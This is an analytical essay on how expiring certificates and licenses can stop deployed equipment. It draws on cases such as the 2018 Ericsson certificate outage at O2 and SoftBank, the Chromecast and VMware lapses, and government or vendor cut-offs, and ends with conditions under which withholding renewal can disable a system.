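# Expiring certificates and license checks as a way to disable systems in the field

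## How certificates and licenses expire

According to the communications regulator Ofcom's investigation report, *O2 network outage* (2019), a security certificate in software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson expired at 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018. The accident disrupted the British mobile network O2 for almost 23 hours and affected all of its 25 million direct customers.

Much modern equipment will run, or be trusted by other machines, only while it holds an unexpired credential. A credential is a piece of data that is valid for a limited time, such as a certificate, a cryptographic key or a software license. Its lifetime is the time from issue to expiry, and the person or body able to issue the next one is the renewal authority. If no new credential arrives before the old one expires, the equipment may stop working even though nobody has damaged it or sent it a command. Whoever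 controls renewal may therefore also control equipment that its users already own and operate.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic key is a long number that a mathematical procedure takes as input. The draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) from NIST, the American standards institute, compares keys to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination.

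Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's computer combines the message with the private key to produce a short string of data, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then test whether the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. Changing one character of the message makes the test fail. With a sound algorithm, nobody can work out the private key from the public key in any practical amount of time.

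The test establishes that the holder of a particular private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named party, and it is valid between two dates. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the format for the internet. Each certificate contains a serial number, the names of the issuer and the subject (the party that holds the key), the subject's public key, and a start and an end date. The authority's signature covers all of these fields, so nobody else can change the end date without breaking the signature. To renew a certificate, the authority signs a new one with later dates, and the key pair can stay the same.

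To check the authority's signature, a device needs the authority's public key, which may come in another certificate signed by a higher authority. These certificates form a chain that ends at a root certificate, which an authority signs with its own key. The device trusts the root because the device's maker or owner installed it in advance. Cooper and colleagues explain that chains are necessary because a device starts out with only a few trusted authority keys.

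### What a device checks

Suppose a device connects to a server and receives the server's certificate, together with the certificates that link it to a root. The device works down from the root. For each certificate in the chain, the standard procedure is to confirm that:

1. the public key from the level above verifies the signature;
2. the current time falls between the start date and the end date;
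3. the authority has not cancelled the certificate early;
4. the issuer's name matches the name of the authority one level up.

The device also compares the name in the server's certificate, at the bottom of the chain, with the name of the server it is supposed to be connecting to.

One failure anywhere is enough to reject the whole chain. A certificate with years left to run is useless if an intermediate certificate above it has lapsed, so a system's real end date is the earliest one in its chain. (The standard treats the root as a starting assumption and does not apply the date rule to it, though some software tests the root's dates as well.)

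A device needs fresh information from outside only to check whether a certificate has been cancelled early. Everything else it needs is in the certificates themselves, which is why Cooper and colleagues note that certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage. A device on a ship with no connection to shore can still determine that a certificate has expired.

A device needs the current date to check whether a certificate or license has expired, and it normally takes the date from its own clock. If that clock is wrong, the device can accept an expired certificate or license, or reject a valid one.

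A certificate's end date matters only if software enforces it. After expiry the keys still work mathematically and the signature still verifies, but software that follows the standard will reject the certificate. The software's developers decide what happens next. Web browsers are strict. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a test that pointed browsers at sites with deliberately bad certificates, including an expired one, and reports that every standard browser blocked the sites when no corporate proxy stood in between. Designers of other equipment have more latitude and can have it record a warning, drop one function or halt altogether.

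### Why certificates expire at all

Expiry is a design choice, because the standard provides a special end date, the last second of the year 9999, for certificates with no sensible expiry date. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a device whose certificate ties its model and serial number to its key for its whole working life. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, calls using this date foolhardy. An issuer that stops tracking whether such certificates are still good must also make sure that no valid chain leads to them, for instance by letting the authority's certificate above them expire. A device with a lifelong certificate can therefore still depend on the expiry date of the authority's certificate.

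The usual argument for giving certificates an end date is that someone who copies a private key can pose as its owner only while the certificate remains valid. Aas (2015), in *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*, explained that Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that now issues more certificates than any other, chose short lifetimes partly to reduce how long stolen keys and wrongly issued certificates stay usable. APNIC doubts that a further cut from 90 days to 45 achieves much, since attackers now do their damage within minutes. That seems right as an objection to a particular lifetime, but it is a much weaker objection to having an end date at all, because without one a stolen key stays useful until everybody who might accept the certificate learns that it has been cancelled.

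Expiry also phases out old cryptography. If researchers find a weakness in a signature algorithm, the certificates that rely on it eventually lapse, and the authority can issue replacements that use a stronger one. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for the web, makes this argument in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The ballot lowers the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days by March 2029. It also argues that certificates go out of date, since they record what was true on the day of issue and internet domains change hands.

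Not every issuer was convinced. *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) opened a debate on the forum's mailing list, in which Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the certificate authority HARICA compared certificates to passports. He wrote that people change their names rarely enough that governments issue passports for five or ten years, and that replacing them yearly would cost a great deal and add almost no security. He also pointed out that switching to a new cryptographic algorithm requires new software everywhere as well as new certificates. HARICA wanted to stop shortening certificate lifetimes at about 100 days, but it voted for the ballot, as did 24 other issuers and all four browser makers that took part. No one voted against it.

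These rules apply only to certificates for servers on the public internet. A manufacturer or an army that runs its own certificate authority sets its own expiration dates.

### Revocation and renewal

Zacharopoulos did concede one of the ballot's points, that revocation works poorly at the scale of the internet. Revocation means cancelling a certificate before its expiry date. This is difficult because copies of the certificate may be on any number of machines that the authority cannot access. The authority can only publish the revocation and hope that those who rely on the certificate check for it.

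The older method of announcing cancelled certificates is a signed list of their serial numbers, which the authority reissues at intervals. A list that APNIC downloaded from Let's Encrypt in April 2026 held 1,562 entries, and the next edition was due nine days later, so a machine with the current list could go on accepting a newly cancelled certificate for more than a week. Browsers mostly stopped fetching these lists in full because it took too long. The alternative is to ask the authority about a single certificate over the network while the connection waits. Let's Encrypt was answering about 340 billion such queries a month at the start of 2025. Chrome, the dominant browser, has not sent them since 2012. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes that most browsers that do send them will connect anyway if they cannot reach the authority's server.

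Both methods are harder to use with small connected devices. *Atlas* (2026), a proposal for authenticating devices from different vendors, calls them impractical for such devices because of the size of the lists, the frequency of updates and the demands on the network. It proposes sending compressed lists to the gateways and servers that the devices talk to. An organisation with a few thousand machines on a closed network would have less trouble with the size of the lists, but a machine out of contact would still miss updates.

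A designer could make a device refuse every certificate whose status it cannot confirm. An outage at the authority's server would then stop everything that depended on it, so most designers have preferred to let the connection proceed.

Expiry takes effect without a message, because the end date is written into the certificate when it is issued. Revocation needs a message to get through, and the system carries on if none does. The CA/Browser Forum calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable", in contrast to services that report revocations. That claim holds up well for browsers, but in other equipment the reliability of expiry depends on the date check that the designer put in.

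Some fifteen years ago, Adam Langley of Google argued that certificates should last a few days, so that nobody would need revocation: "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." APNIC, which quotes him, knew of nobody who had tried this, but Let's Encrypt had come close three months before APNIC's article. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced certificates that last 160 hours, arguing that revocation is unreliable and leaves many users exposed until the certificate expires. These certificates are optional, and the default is still 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

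Langley was writing about website security, not disabling equipment, but he did see a drawback to his scheme. Nobody would care if the authority's servers went down for six hours, but an outage lasting days would be a problem. The shorter a certificate's lifetime, the more its holder depends on the issuer being reachable and willing to renew it. A device cannot distinguish whether a certificate expired because the issuer had a breakdown, made a clerical mistake or decided not to renew. Only the last is withheld renewal, in which the renewal authority deliberately lets a credential lapse.

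Holders guard against accidental expiry by renewing early. Aas recommended replacing a 90-day certificate every 60 days, which leaves a month to fix any failure. This works only where certificates are easy to replace. A hard-coded certificate, like the one in the O2 failure, is part of the software, so replacing it means changing the software.

### Licenses

A software license can work in much the same way as a certificate, but for a commercial purpose. The simplest kind is a file that lists the customer's name, the product, the functions the customer has paid for, an end date, and often an identifier for one particular machine. The vendor signs the file with a private key, and the program contains the matching public key. When the program starts, it verifies the signature, confirms that the file is for this product and machine, and compares the end date with the clock. It can do all this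 without a network connection. To renew the license, the vendor sends a new file.

Other programs need permission from a license server, a computer that they contact at start-up or at intervals. The server checks whether the customer's license is in order and sends back a permission that usually lasts for a limited time, so each successful check-in renews it. If the vendor runs the server, the customer's equipment must contact the vendor regularly. If the customer runs it on its own premises, daily operation doesn't require that contact, but the server typically relies on a signed file from the vendor, and that file may also expire.

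A failed check-in may mean that the customer has stopped paying, or only that a cable has broken. Vendors therefore often let a system keep working for a grace period after a credential lapses or a license check fails. If each permission lasts 7 days and the vendor allows 30 days of grace after that, a machine that loses contact just after a check-in will run for 37 days, and one that loses contact just before its next check-in will run for about 30. When the grace period ends, the program may refuse to start, switch off some functions or only display reminders, depending on what the vendor chose. The certificate standard has no grace period. A certificate is valid up to and including the second in its end date and invalid afterwards, so any leniency has to come from software that departs from the standard.

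Certificates and licenses both have an end date that software checks, and only the issuer can supply a replacement. A certificate lets other parties know whom they are dealing with, and when it expires, it is usually their machines that refuse the connection. A license ensures that the user has paid or has the vendor's permission, and when it expires, the program itself stops. The license's end date is meant to stop the program, whereas stoppage caused by an expired certificate is an unwanted side effect.

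Certificates and licenses also differ in who can renew them. A public website owner refused by one certificate authority can go to another, whereas a licensee can go only to the vendor. Thirty authorities voted on the 2025 ballot alone. But if equipment accepts only certificates that lead back to its manufacturer's own root, its owner is in the same position as a licensee, because only the manufacturer, or an authority it has approved, can sign the next certificate.

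## What happens at expiry: the Ericsson failure and other cases

### The failure of 6 December 2018

The certificate that brought down O2's network was in an Ericsson program called the SGSN–MME (Serving GPRS Support Node – Mobility Management Entity). The program runs on central machines, often called packet switches, that track each phone's location and control its connection to the network. If these machines fail, a phone can be next to a working mast and still have no service.

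O2 lost data service on its 2G, 3G and 4G networks at 4:30 in the morning, when the certificate expired. According to Ofcom, the company's incident team started work within 20 minutes and called in Ericsson's engineers, but finding a working fix took around 12 hours. O2 had 2G and 3G running again by 9:30 that evening. It started bringing back 4G at 11:30 and finished at 3:12 the next morning. O2 restored service in stages because reconnecting everybody at once could have overloaded the network, and some calls and texts were disrupted in the meantime.

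The outage affected more than phone users. Daffron and Quantrill (2018), in *Supply chain disruption hits O2 network causing global outage*, reported that taxi drivers could not connect with passengers and that the outage disrupted electronic timetables at London bus stops. Angus council in Scotland announced that none of the parking meters in its off-street car parks worked, according to TelecomTV.

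Some reports put the number of British users at 32 million rather than 25 million. The larger figure includes customers of virtual operators, which sell mobile service under their own brands on O2's network. TechRadar's *O2 network outage over as UK 4G restored* added seven million customers of Sky Mobile, Tesco Mobile and giffgaff to O2's own 25 million. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* gave 32 million as the number of subscribers cut off, while Computer Weekly's *Software failure paralyses O2's 4G network* gave it as the number of active connections, of which one person can have more than one.

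SoftBank, Japan's third-largest mobile operator, used the same software. According to its *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), its 4G service was down from 1:39 pm to 6:04 pm local time. The company later counted about 30.6 million affected lines. Phones switched to the older 3G network, which became so congested that it was also hard to use. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded that QR-code payments and delivery services that used SoftBank phones stopped working around the country, and that customers crowded into the company's shops.

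According to SoftBank, Ericsson told it that the same software had failed at the same time at operators in 11 countries. Ericsson's public statement, *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), mentioned only a limited number of customers in multiple countries, all using one of two specific versions of the program. Not every Ericsson customer had one of those versions. Telstra, an Australian operator building its 5G network with Ericsson, told iTnews that it was not affected.

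### How the certificate stopped the switches

SoftBank explained the certificate's role in slides for a ministry panel that reviews telecommunications accidents. Each switch has a monitoring function that checks on other parts of the switch, such as its load and user management, over an encrypted connection that needs a valid certificate. The certificate had no part in carrying calls or data. But when it expired, the monitoring function could no longer get its readings, and the switch's software treated this as a system fault and restarted the switch. Restarting could not help because the certificate was still expired.

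SoftBank had not asked for this arrangement. According to the minutes of the panel's hearing, *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2019), the company said the certificate belonged to a software extension made for someone else. The previous version of the software had no certificate.

SoftBank has since asked for the software to be redesigned so that it restarts a switch only when a fault threatens the service. For any other fault, it would raise a warning and keep running. With that design, the certificate could probably have expired on 6 December without any customer noticing.

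In its initial analysis, Ericsson identified an expired certificate as the main issue, and the press repeated this. Limoncelli (2018), in *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, objected that failures have contributing factors rather than a single root cause. He listed seven factors that could be called the root cause as reasonably as the expiry, including that nobody monitored the end date and that people renew certificates too rarely to become good at it. Several of these don't fit the O2 outage well because they assume that the operator could have renewed the certificate, which O2 could not do.

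His general point still holds. The failure could happen only because a monitoring function could not work without the certificate, and other software restarted a switch whenever the monitoring failed. The certificate also had to expire while the software was still in use, which one member of the Japanese panel thought was easy to avoid. No outside certificate authority had issued the certificate, so nothing prevented a much longer lifetime, and the member supposed that the engineer who issued it had not thought about it. The end date determined when the switches would fail, but expiry caused a failure only because of how the rest of the software handled it.

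### Why the usual precautions did not help

O2 did not know that the software contained a hard-coded certificate. Ofcom found that nobody had ever told O2 about it or warned that it might be a risk. SoftBank could not look up the certificate's expiry date. According to the ministry's report on the year's accidents, only a subcontractor of the equipment vendor could view the certificate. If that is right, Ericsson itself could not have checked when its customers' networks would fail.

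Testing did not reveal the problem either. O2's contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing new software before acceptance, and Ofcom considered O2's testing procedures robust, but their designers had not considered this kind of error. An ordinary test shows how software behaves on the day of the test. SoftBank began installing the faulty version on 14 March 2018 and ran it alongside the old one until 26 April. It then relied on the new version for another seven months, and the software worked normally until the certificate expired. Testers can find such a fault by setting a test machine's clock forward. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications now recommends doing this up to the date the operator plans to retire the equipment.

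Spare equipment did not help because it ran the same software. SoftBank had one centre in the east of Japan and one in the west, and each could take over from the other. If each centre independently had a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, both would fail on the same day about once in a million days. But the second centre adds no protection against expiry if both contain the same end date. The ministry noted that its standards for operators had not specifically covered a software fault that disables the active and standby machines together.

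The simultaneous failure also misled SoftBank's engineers. Because both centres had gone down at once, they suspected the transmission equipment that the centres shared, and they first looked into that day's maintenance work. From 2:45 to 3:04 pm they disconnected some of the shared equipment, which had no effect. Base stations and other machines around the switches were sending out floods of alarms, and the logs that might have helped were stored on the failed switches. The engineers did not identify the switches as the likely cause until 3:54 pm, two and a quarter hours after the failure began.

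O2 could not recover without Ericsson, because the certificate was hard-coded and only Ericsson could write new software for its own switches. SoftBank also depended on Ericsson to find out what had gone wrong, but it already had a working version of the software, because it kept several older versions on its own backup servers. At 4:22 pm it began putting the previous version back on every switch. Western Japan had service again at 5:35 and the whole country at 6:04. The Japanese ministry's conclusion that SoftBank could not have located and repaired the fault alone therefore looks a little too strong. SoftBank's outage lasted about a fifth as long as O2's, but Ofcom did not describe the fix that O2 eventually used, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the stored copies.

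Ofcom investigated whether O2 had broken its legal duty to take all appropriate steps to protect the availability of its network, and concluded in November 2019 that it had not. It found that O2 had a suitable contract, tested its suppliers' software rigorously and responded quickly. Ofcom did not think further precautions against this particular fault would have been technically or commercially feasible beforehand. It added that hiring a supplier does not relieve an operator of its duty, and that in future it would expect operators to seek assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates.

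The claim about feasibility is open to doubt, at least on the technical side. SoftBank made tests with a future date compulsory in its laboratory on 10 December 2018, four days after the failure. The operators could have run such tests earlier but had no reason to. The Japanese ministry was also less forgiving than Ofcom. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the ministry instructed SoftBank in January 2019 to improve its response. Still, Ofcom's finding is sobering for anyone who operates bought-in equipment, because the regulator thought that a large company with competent staff and a proper contract could not reasonably have known that its nationwide service depended on one date.

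### Three responses to expiry

Ericsson's switches stopped working, but software can respond to an expired credential less drastically. It can disable some functions and leave the rest running, or it can keep the whole system running but block certain updates.

**The system stops.** Google's second-generation Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. On 9 March 2025 many of these devices, and the related Chromecast Audio, stopped working. Thomson (2025) reported in The Register that users had traced the fault to an intermediate certificate that Google had created to authenticate the devices, and which had expired at 16:44 UTC that day after ten years. That one expired certificate invalidated the whole chain, so other equipment no longer accepted the devices as genuine, even though their hardware was fine.

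According to *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025), the error message reported an "untrusted device" and suggested that the firmware, the software built into the device, could be outdated. It did not mention expiry. Many owners responded by restoring their Chromecasts to factory settings and then could not set them up again. Google (2025) asked people not to do a factory reset, but users on its forum complained that its troubleshooting pages still recommended one.

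Google said on 11 March that it had found the cause, although its updates never named the certificate. It began sending out new firmware two days later and declared the fault fixed on 17 March. Owners who had reset their devices also needed a new version of the phone app, which did not reach everybody until 20 March, eleven days after the expiry. Some users had worked around the problem before then by changing the date on their phones. Google could repair the devices remotely because they could evidently still download firmware. If the lapsed certificate had also protected the download, owners would have needed another way to install the repair.

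**The system loses some functions.** VMware's ESX software runs many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, on one physical server. Campus Technology's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008) quotes the chief executive, Paul Maritz, on what happened to customers who had installed the latest update. The license expired when a server's clock reached 12 August 2008, even if the customer had paid. VMware's developers had put a time limit into the software during development and forgotten to disable it before release.

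Customers could not switch on virtual machines or move them from one server to another. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) describes those two failures and does not mention any interruption to machines that were already running. A company that did not need to restart anything could therefore have got through the day with little trouble. The longer such a fault lasts, the more machines need restarting, so a partial loss can become a complete one.

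Each server used its own clock, so the fault spread around the world as the date changed, and VMware's staff in Australia reported it first. An American company that heard the news from Australia had some hours to prepare. The Ericsson certificate, in contrast, expired everywhere at the same instant, 4:30 am in Britain and 1:30 pm in Japan, so no mobile operator could get advance warning from another's failure.

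VMware's customers could also get around the expiry by setting their servers' clocks back, but VMware warned that this could break databases, mail servers and anything else that needed the correct time. When somebody asked whether the company could open a "licensing backdoor" as an emergency measure, VMware replied that its code did not contain one. It issued emergency patches soon afterwards and a corrected version of the whole update on 14 August.

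In both the VMware and Ericsson cases, the failure affected customers who had installed the newer software, but not those who had put off the update. This is awkward for anyone who recommends prompt updating, but it is hardly a general argument against it, because updates repair so many security flaws.

**The system keeps working but can no longer be updated.** Secure Boot, a feature of modern PCs, checks the signatures on the first software to run when the computer starts, before Windows loads. It relies on certificates stored in the computer's firmware. Microsoft issued the original set in 2011, and they began to expire in June 2026. Unlike the other lapses described here, this one was foreseen, and Microsoft had a replacement set from 2023 ready to distribute.

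Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted that a computer without the new certificates would still start, work normally and install ordinary Windows updates. But it would not receive new protections for the start-up process, including fixes for newly discovered flaws and updated lists of start-up software that is no longer trusted. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* attributed this partly to Microsoft's limited ability to sign new lists with the old certificate once it has expired. A computer that misses the renewal therefore continues to trust start-up software that Microsoft later revokes.

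The prediction has held so far. All four 2011 certificates had expired by late October 2026. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported that computers without the 2023 certificates still started but no longer received patches for the start-up process. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) described the same outcome a week later. The firmware evidently does not block start-up when a certificate expires, which is why an expiry that affected PCs worldwide caused no outage comparable to O2's.

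The milder response still causes problems, but later. Microsoft expects a computer in this condition to become less secure as people discover new flaws. In *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), Microsoft adds that newer operating systems, firmware or hardware may eventually fail to load on it, and that computers with unsupported versions of Windows will not get the new certificates. These versions include Windows 10 and everything older, unless the owner has enrolled in Microsoft's extended support. As the renewal authority, Microsoft has decided whom to leave out, but it announced the policy in advance and applied it by product version.

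The certificates that computers use to confirm that they are connected to a genuine Microsoft update server expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Most computers will get the replacements through their normal monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need an administrator to act. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) warns that computers that miss the change could stop receiving security fixes. They would then have trouble getting the replacement certificates, which normally arrive through updates.

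### Warnings that reached nobody

O2 had no warning because it had no access to the certificate. Lucidworks, which provides search software over the internet, managed its own certificate and alarm but still let the certificate expire on 27 July 2026. It published a candid account the next day, *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026).

The company renewed this certificate by hand. On 27 June, 30 days before it expired, a monitoring program sent a warning to an internal channel, and nobody acted on it. Increasingly urgent warnings were due to follow, but from 1 July a fault stopped them from reaching the system that alerts the responsible staff. The monitoring program kept producing warnings, and nobody noticed that they were not arriving because Lucidworks had no way to check that its alerts were delivered.

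At 17:56 UTC on 27 July, Lucidworks customers lost access to the platform's control pages. Searches continued to work, but Lucidworks stopped collecting data on how people used its customers' search pages, and could not recover what it missed over the next hour or so. The company had new certificates in place by 19:03 and declared the incident over at 19:24, 88 minutes after it began. It might have recovered faster if it had not switched to a different certificate provider, which first had to verify that Lucidworks owned the domains.

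Lucidworks was as badly prepared as O2 when its certificate expired, arguably worse, since it had been warned. It recovered in an hour and a half because its engineers could read the error, see which certificate had expired and get another from a supplier of their choice, none of which O2's engineers could do. The length of an outage seems to depend much more on who can replace the credential than on the expiry itself, although the comparison is rough because the two companies' systems differ so much in size.

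### From accident to intent

These cases show that a lapsed credential can disable equipment in service quickly and on a large scale. A single expiry date in one piece of software cut off tens of millions of people, including O2 customers, on two continents within minutes of each other.

These cases are much weaker evidence that somebody could do this on purpose. No one picked 6 December 2018 as a day to shut down mobile networks. The end date was fixed before Ericsson shipped the software, apparently without much thought, and the company may not have been able to look it up. There was also no procedure for renewing the certificate, so nobody could have refused to renew it. Google and Lucidworks controlled renewal of their certificates, but they harmed their own customers and hurried to repair the damage. Neither Ofcom nor the Japanese ministry suggested that anyone had intended the Ericsson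 failure.

A deliberately planted failure might be hard to detect in advance. A member of the Japanese panel suggested that software could be made to malfunction on a particular date, such as Christmas, and doubted that tests with a future date would catch it. Because an expired certificate stays expired, a tester can find the failure by setting the clock to any later date, but would miss a one-day fault unless they happened to try that day. The panel had no evidence that anyone had planted such a fault.

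The repair times are also a poor guide to how long an outage would last after a deliberate lapse. Ericsson, Google and VMware all put engineers to work on restoring service. A supplier that had let a credential lapse on purpose would presumably not help, which would make the outage longer. Customers are not always helpless without the supplier, since SoftBank restored its network with old software it had kept and some Chromecast owners kept their devices working by setting a false date. But none of these accidents tested how customers would manage entirely on their own.

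## Withholding renewal as a way to disable a system

To disable equipment by doing nothing, a renewal authority needs more than an end date in the software. Five conditions have to hold together:

1. The system enforces an expiry date or a periodic check.
2. What the user loses at the lapse matters.
3. Only one authority can renew the credential.
4. The user cannot replace the credential, or the system, in time.
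5. The authority is able to choose not to renew.

When all five conditions hold, the authority has the power to disable the system by withholding renewal, even if it never does. A supplier might renew on time for thirty years and have that power throughout.

The third condition is about who can prevent renewal, which isn't always clear from the name on the certificate. If three companies can each issue the next credential but one government can forbid all three from doing so, the user effectively depends on that one government.

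The fourth condition is that replacing the system or getting it working again would take longer than the time left on its certificates plus the time its user could manage without it. Suppose an army's radios have 60 days left on their certificates, the army could manage for 10 days without radios, and buying different ones would take a year. The army has 70 days and needs 365, so the condition holds. If the army has also kept an older version of the software that needs no certificate, and can reinstall it in a week, the condition fails.

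To meet the fifth condition, an authority must know that a renewal is due, be able to issue it and be free to refuse. A contract or law that requires renewal gives the authority more to lose by refusing, but it can still refuse.

### Other ways to disable the same equipment

A supplier or government could disable equipment in several other ways. They differ mainly in what has to reach the equipment.

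| Method | What the controlling party does | What must arrive | When the equipment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld renewal | Nothing | Nothing | At the end date, or after any grace period |
| Kill switch | Sends a command | The command | On receipt |
| Revocation | Publishes a cancellation | News of the cancellation, at the machines that rely on the credential | When those machines next check, if they check at all |
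| Harmful update | Sends altered software | The software, which somebody or some program must install | Whenever the update's author chose |
| Embargo on spare parts | Stops deliveries | Nothing | Gradually, as parts wear out |

An army that distrusts its supplier can disconnect its equipment from outside networks, which blocks commands, revocation notices and updates. Disconnecting doesn't stop credentials from expiring, and it can make expiry certain because it also blocks new credentials unless someone delivers them by hand.

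The renewal authority has to wait for the current credentials to expire. If they last a year and a crisis breaks out a month after renewal, withholding the next renewal has no effect for eleven months, whereas a kill switch works on any day. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay. A vendor whose license server grants permission for an hour at a time can stop a program almost as fast as with a kill switch. But if the vendor sends nothing, equipment that needs hourly permission stops, while equipment with a kill switch keeps running.

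A hostile supplier could also use an update to introduce an expiry date, as VMware did by mistake in 2008. The update would look routine, and nothing would stop working until months later.

### Lapses that nobody chose

For O2, the Ericsson failure met the first four conditions but not the fifth, which asks whether the authority could have chosen to let the certificate lapse. Ericsson apparently did not know the expiry date, so it could not have decided to withhold the renewal. A supplier can meet this condition without ever having chosen a lapse, even if it has always renewed on time. If one of Ericsson's managers had learned the date in November 2018, the company could have sent out corrected software or kept quiet, and for those few weeks it would have had real power over O2. SoftBank was less exposed because it had stored an older version of the software.

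The US government shutdown of 2018–19 produced many more lapses. Parts of the federal government closed on 22 December 2018 because their funding had run out. In *Tracing Soon-to-Expire Federal .gov Certificates with CT Monitors*, Fisher and McMillion called the expiry of certificates on government websites an unexpected side effect. By 11 January more than 80 had lapsed, on sites including those of NASA, the Department of Justice and the Court of Appeals, according to a count by the internet monitoring company Netcraft that Engadget reported in *Government shutdown has left several US agency websites inaccessible* (2019). SecurityWeek reported that the count later rose above 130 and included a White House address whose certificate had expired on 15 January.

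The effect of an expired certificate depended on how strictly each site enforced expiry. The iTnews article *US .gov sites dropping like flies as certs expire* noted that users can sometimes bypass a browser's warning about an expired certificate. But some government sites were configured so that browsers allowed no exceptions, and those sites became unreachable.

The U.S. shutdown left websites without the staff who looked after them, but it did not necessarily close the authorities that renewed their certificates. *gov security falters during U.S. shutdown* (2019) put the number of federal employees on furlough, or compulsory leave, at around 400,000, and reported that the lapsed Court of Appeals certificate came from DigiCert, a private company. *Manufacturing.gov and White House security suffer under U.S. shutdown* (2019) recorded that nobody was available to renew the manufacturing.gov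 certificate when it expired on 14 January. The case fails the third condition because a public website can get a certificate from many issuers, and there is no sign that any issuer refused.

Renewal takes two parties, one to issue the credential and one to request and install it. If the second party loses the staff who do this, the credential can expire just as it would if the issuer refused to renew it. In a war, casualties or the evacuation of a base could have this effect. Engadget noted that federal employees could have renewed the certificates well before the shutdown. An army that expected trouble could also renew early, provided the issuer agreed.

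### Cut-offs before any end date

Nayara Energy operates an oil refinery in Gujarat with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara. The European Union imposed sanctions on the company on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services.

Accounts differ on when this happened. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) gives the date as Monday 28 July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites sources who told Reuters it was the Tuesday before, apparently 22 July. The earlier date seems more likely, because the Delhi High Court had already taken up Nayara's petition on 28 July.

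Nayara said that its licenses were fully paid up. Microsoft cut the company off in the middle of a contract, so this was not a case of withheld renewal.

The Nayara case is still useful for judging how much such a loss matters and how quickly a customer can find a substitute. While the dispute went on, Nayara got replacement email within days from Rediff, an Indian internet company, but Rediff could not recover the old messages and data in Microsoft's cloud. Nayara's lawyers told the court that the suspension had caused severe operational disruption, but after the services returned, the company said there had been no disruption to business continuity. The refinery had to cut output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after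 the sanctions. Losing email was evidently a nuisance, but there is little evidence that it would have stopped the refinery.

Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services on the morning of 30 July, just before the hearing. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but Thyagarajan (2025), in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw the petition and return if the problem recurred. The court did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

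A government order caused a larger cut-off the following year. On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

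The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the result enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

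Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a global kill switch. The name fits the evening of 12 June reasonably well, since nothing had expired and a company switched off models after a government order. Those models ran on servers rather than on its customers' machines.

The next step was closer to withholding renewal. Rozenshtein thinks the department was most likely relying on its export control rules, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter that makes a license compulsory at once, without the usual public consultation. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as requiring Anthropic to obtain American approval for foreign nationals to use the models. Once the government had imposed this requirement, it could keep foreign customers cut off by not granting approval.

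(An export license is a legal permit, not data that software checks. The models would have run perfectly well without one, and they stopped because Anthropic obeyed the order.)

The government could also grant permission selectively. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Even after the government had lifted the controls altogether, Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

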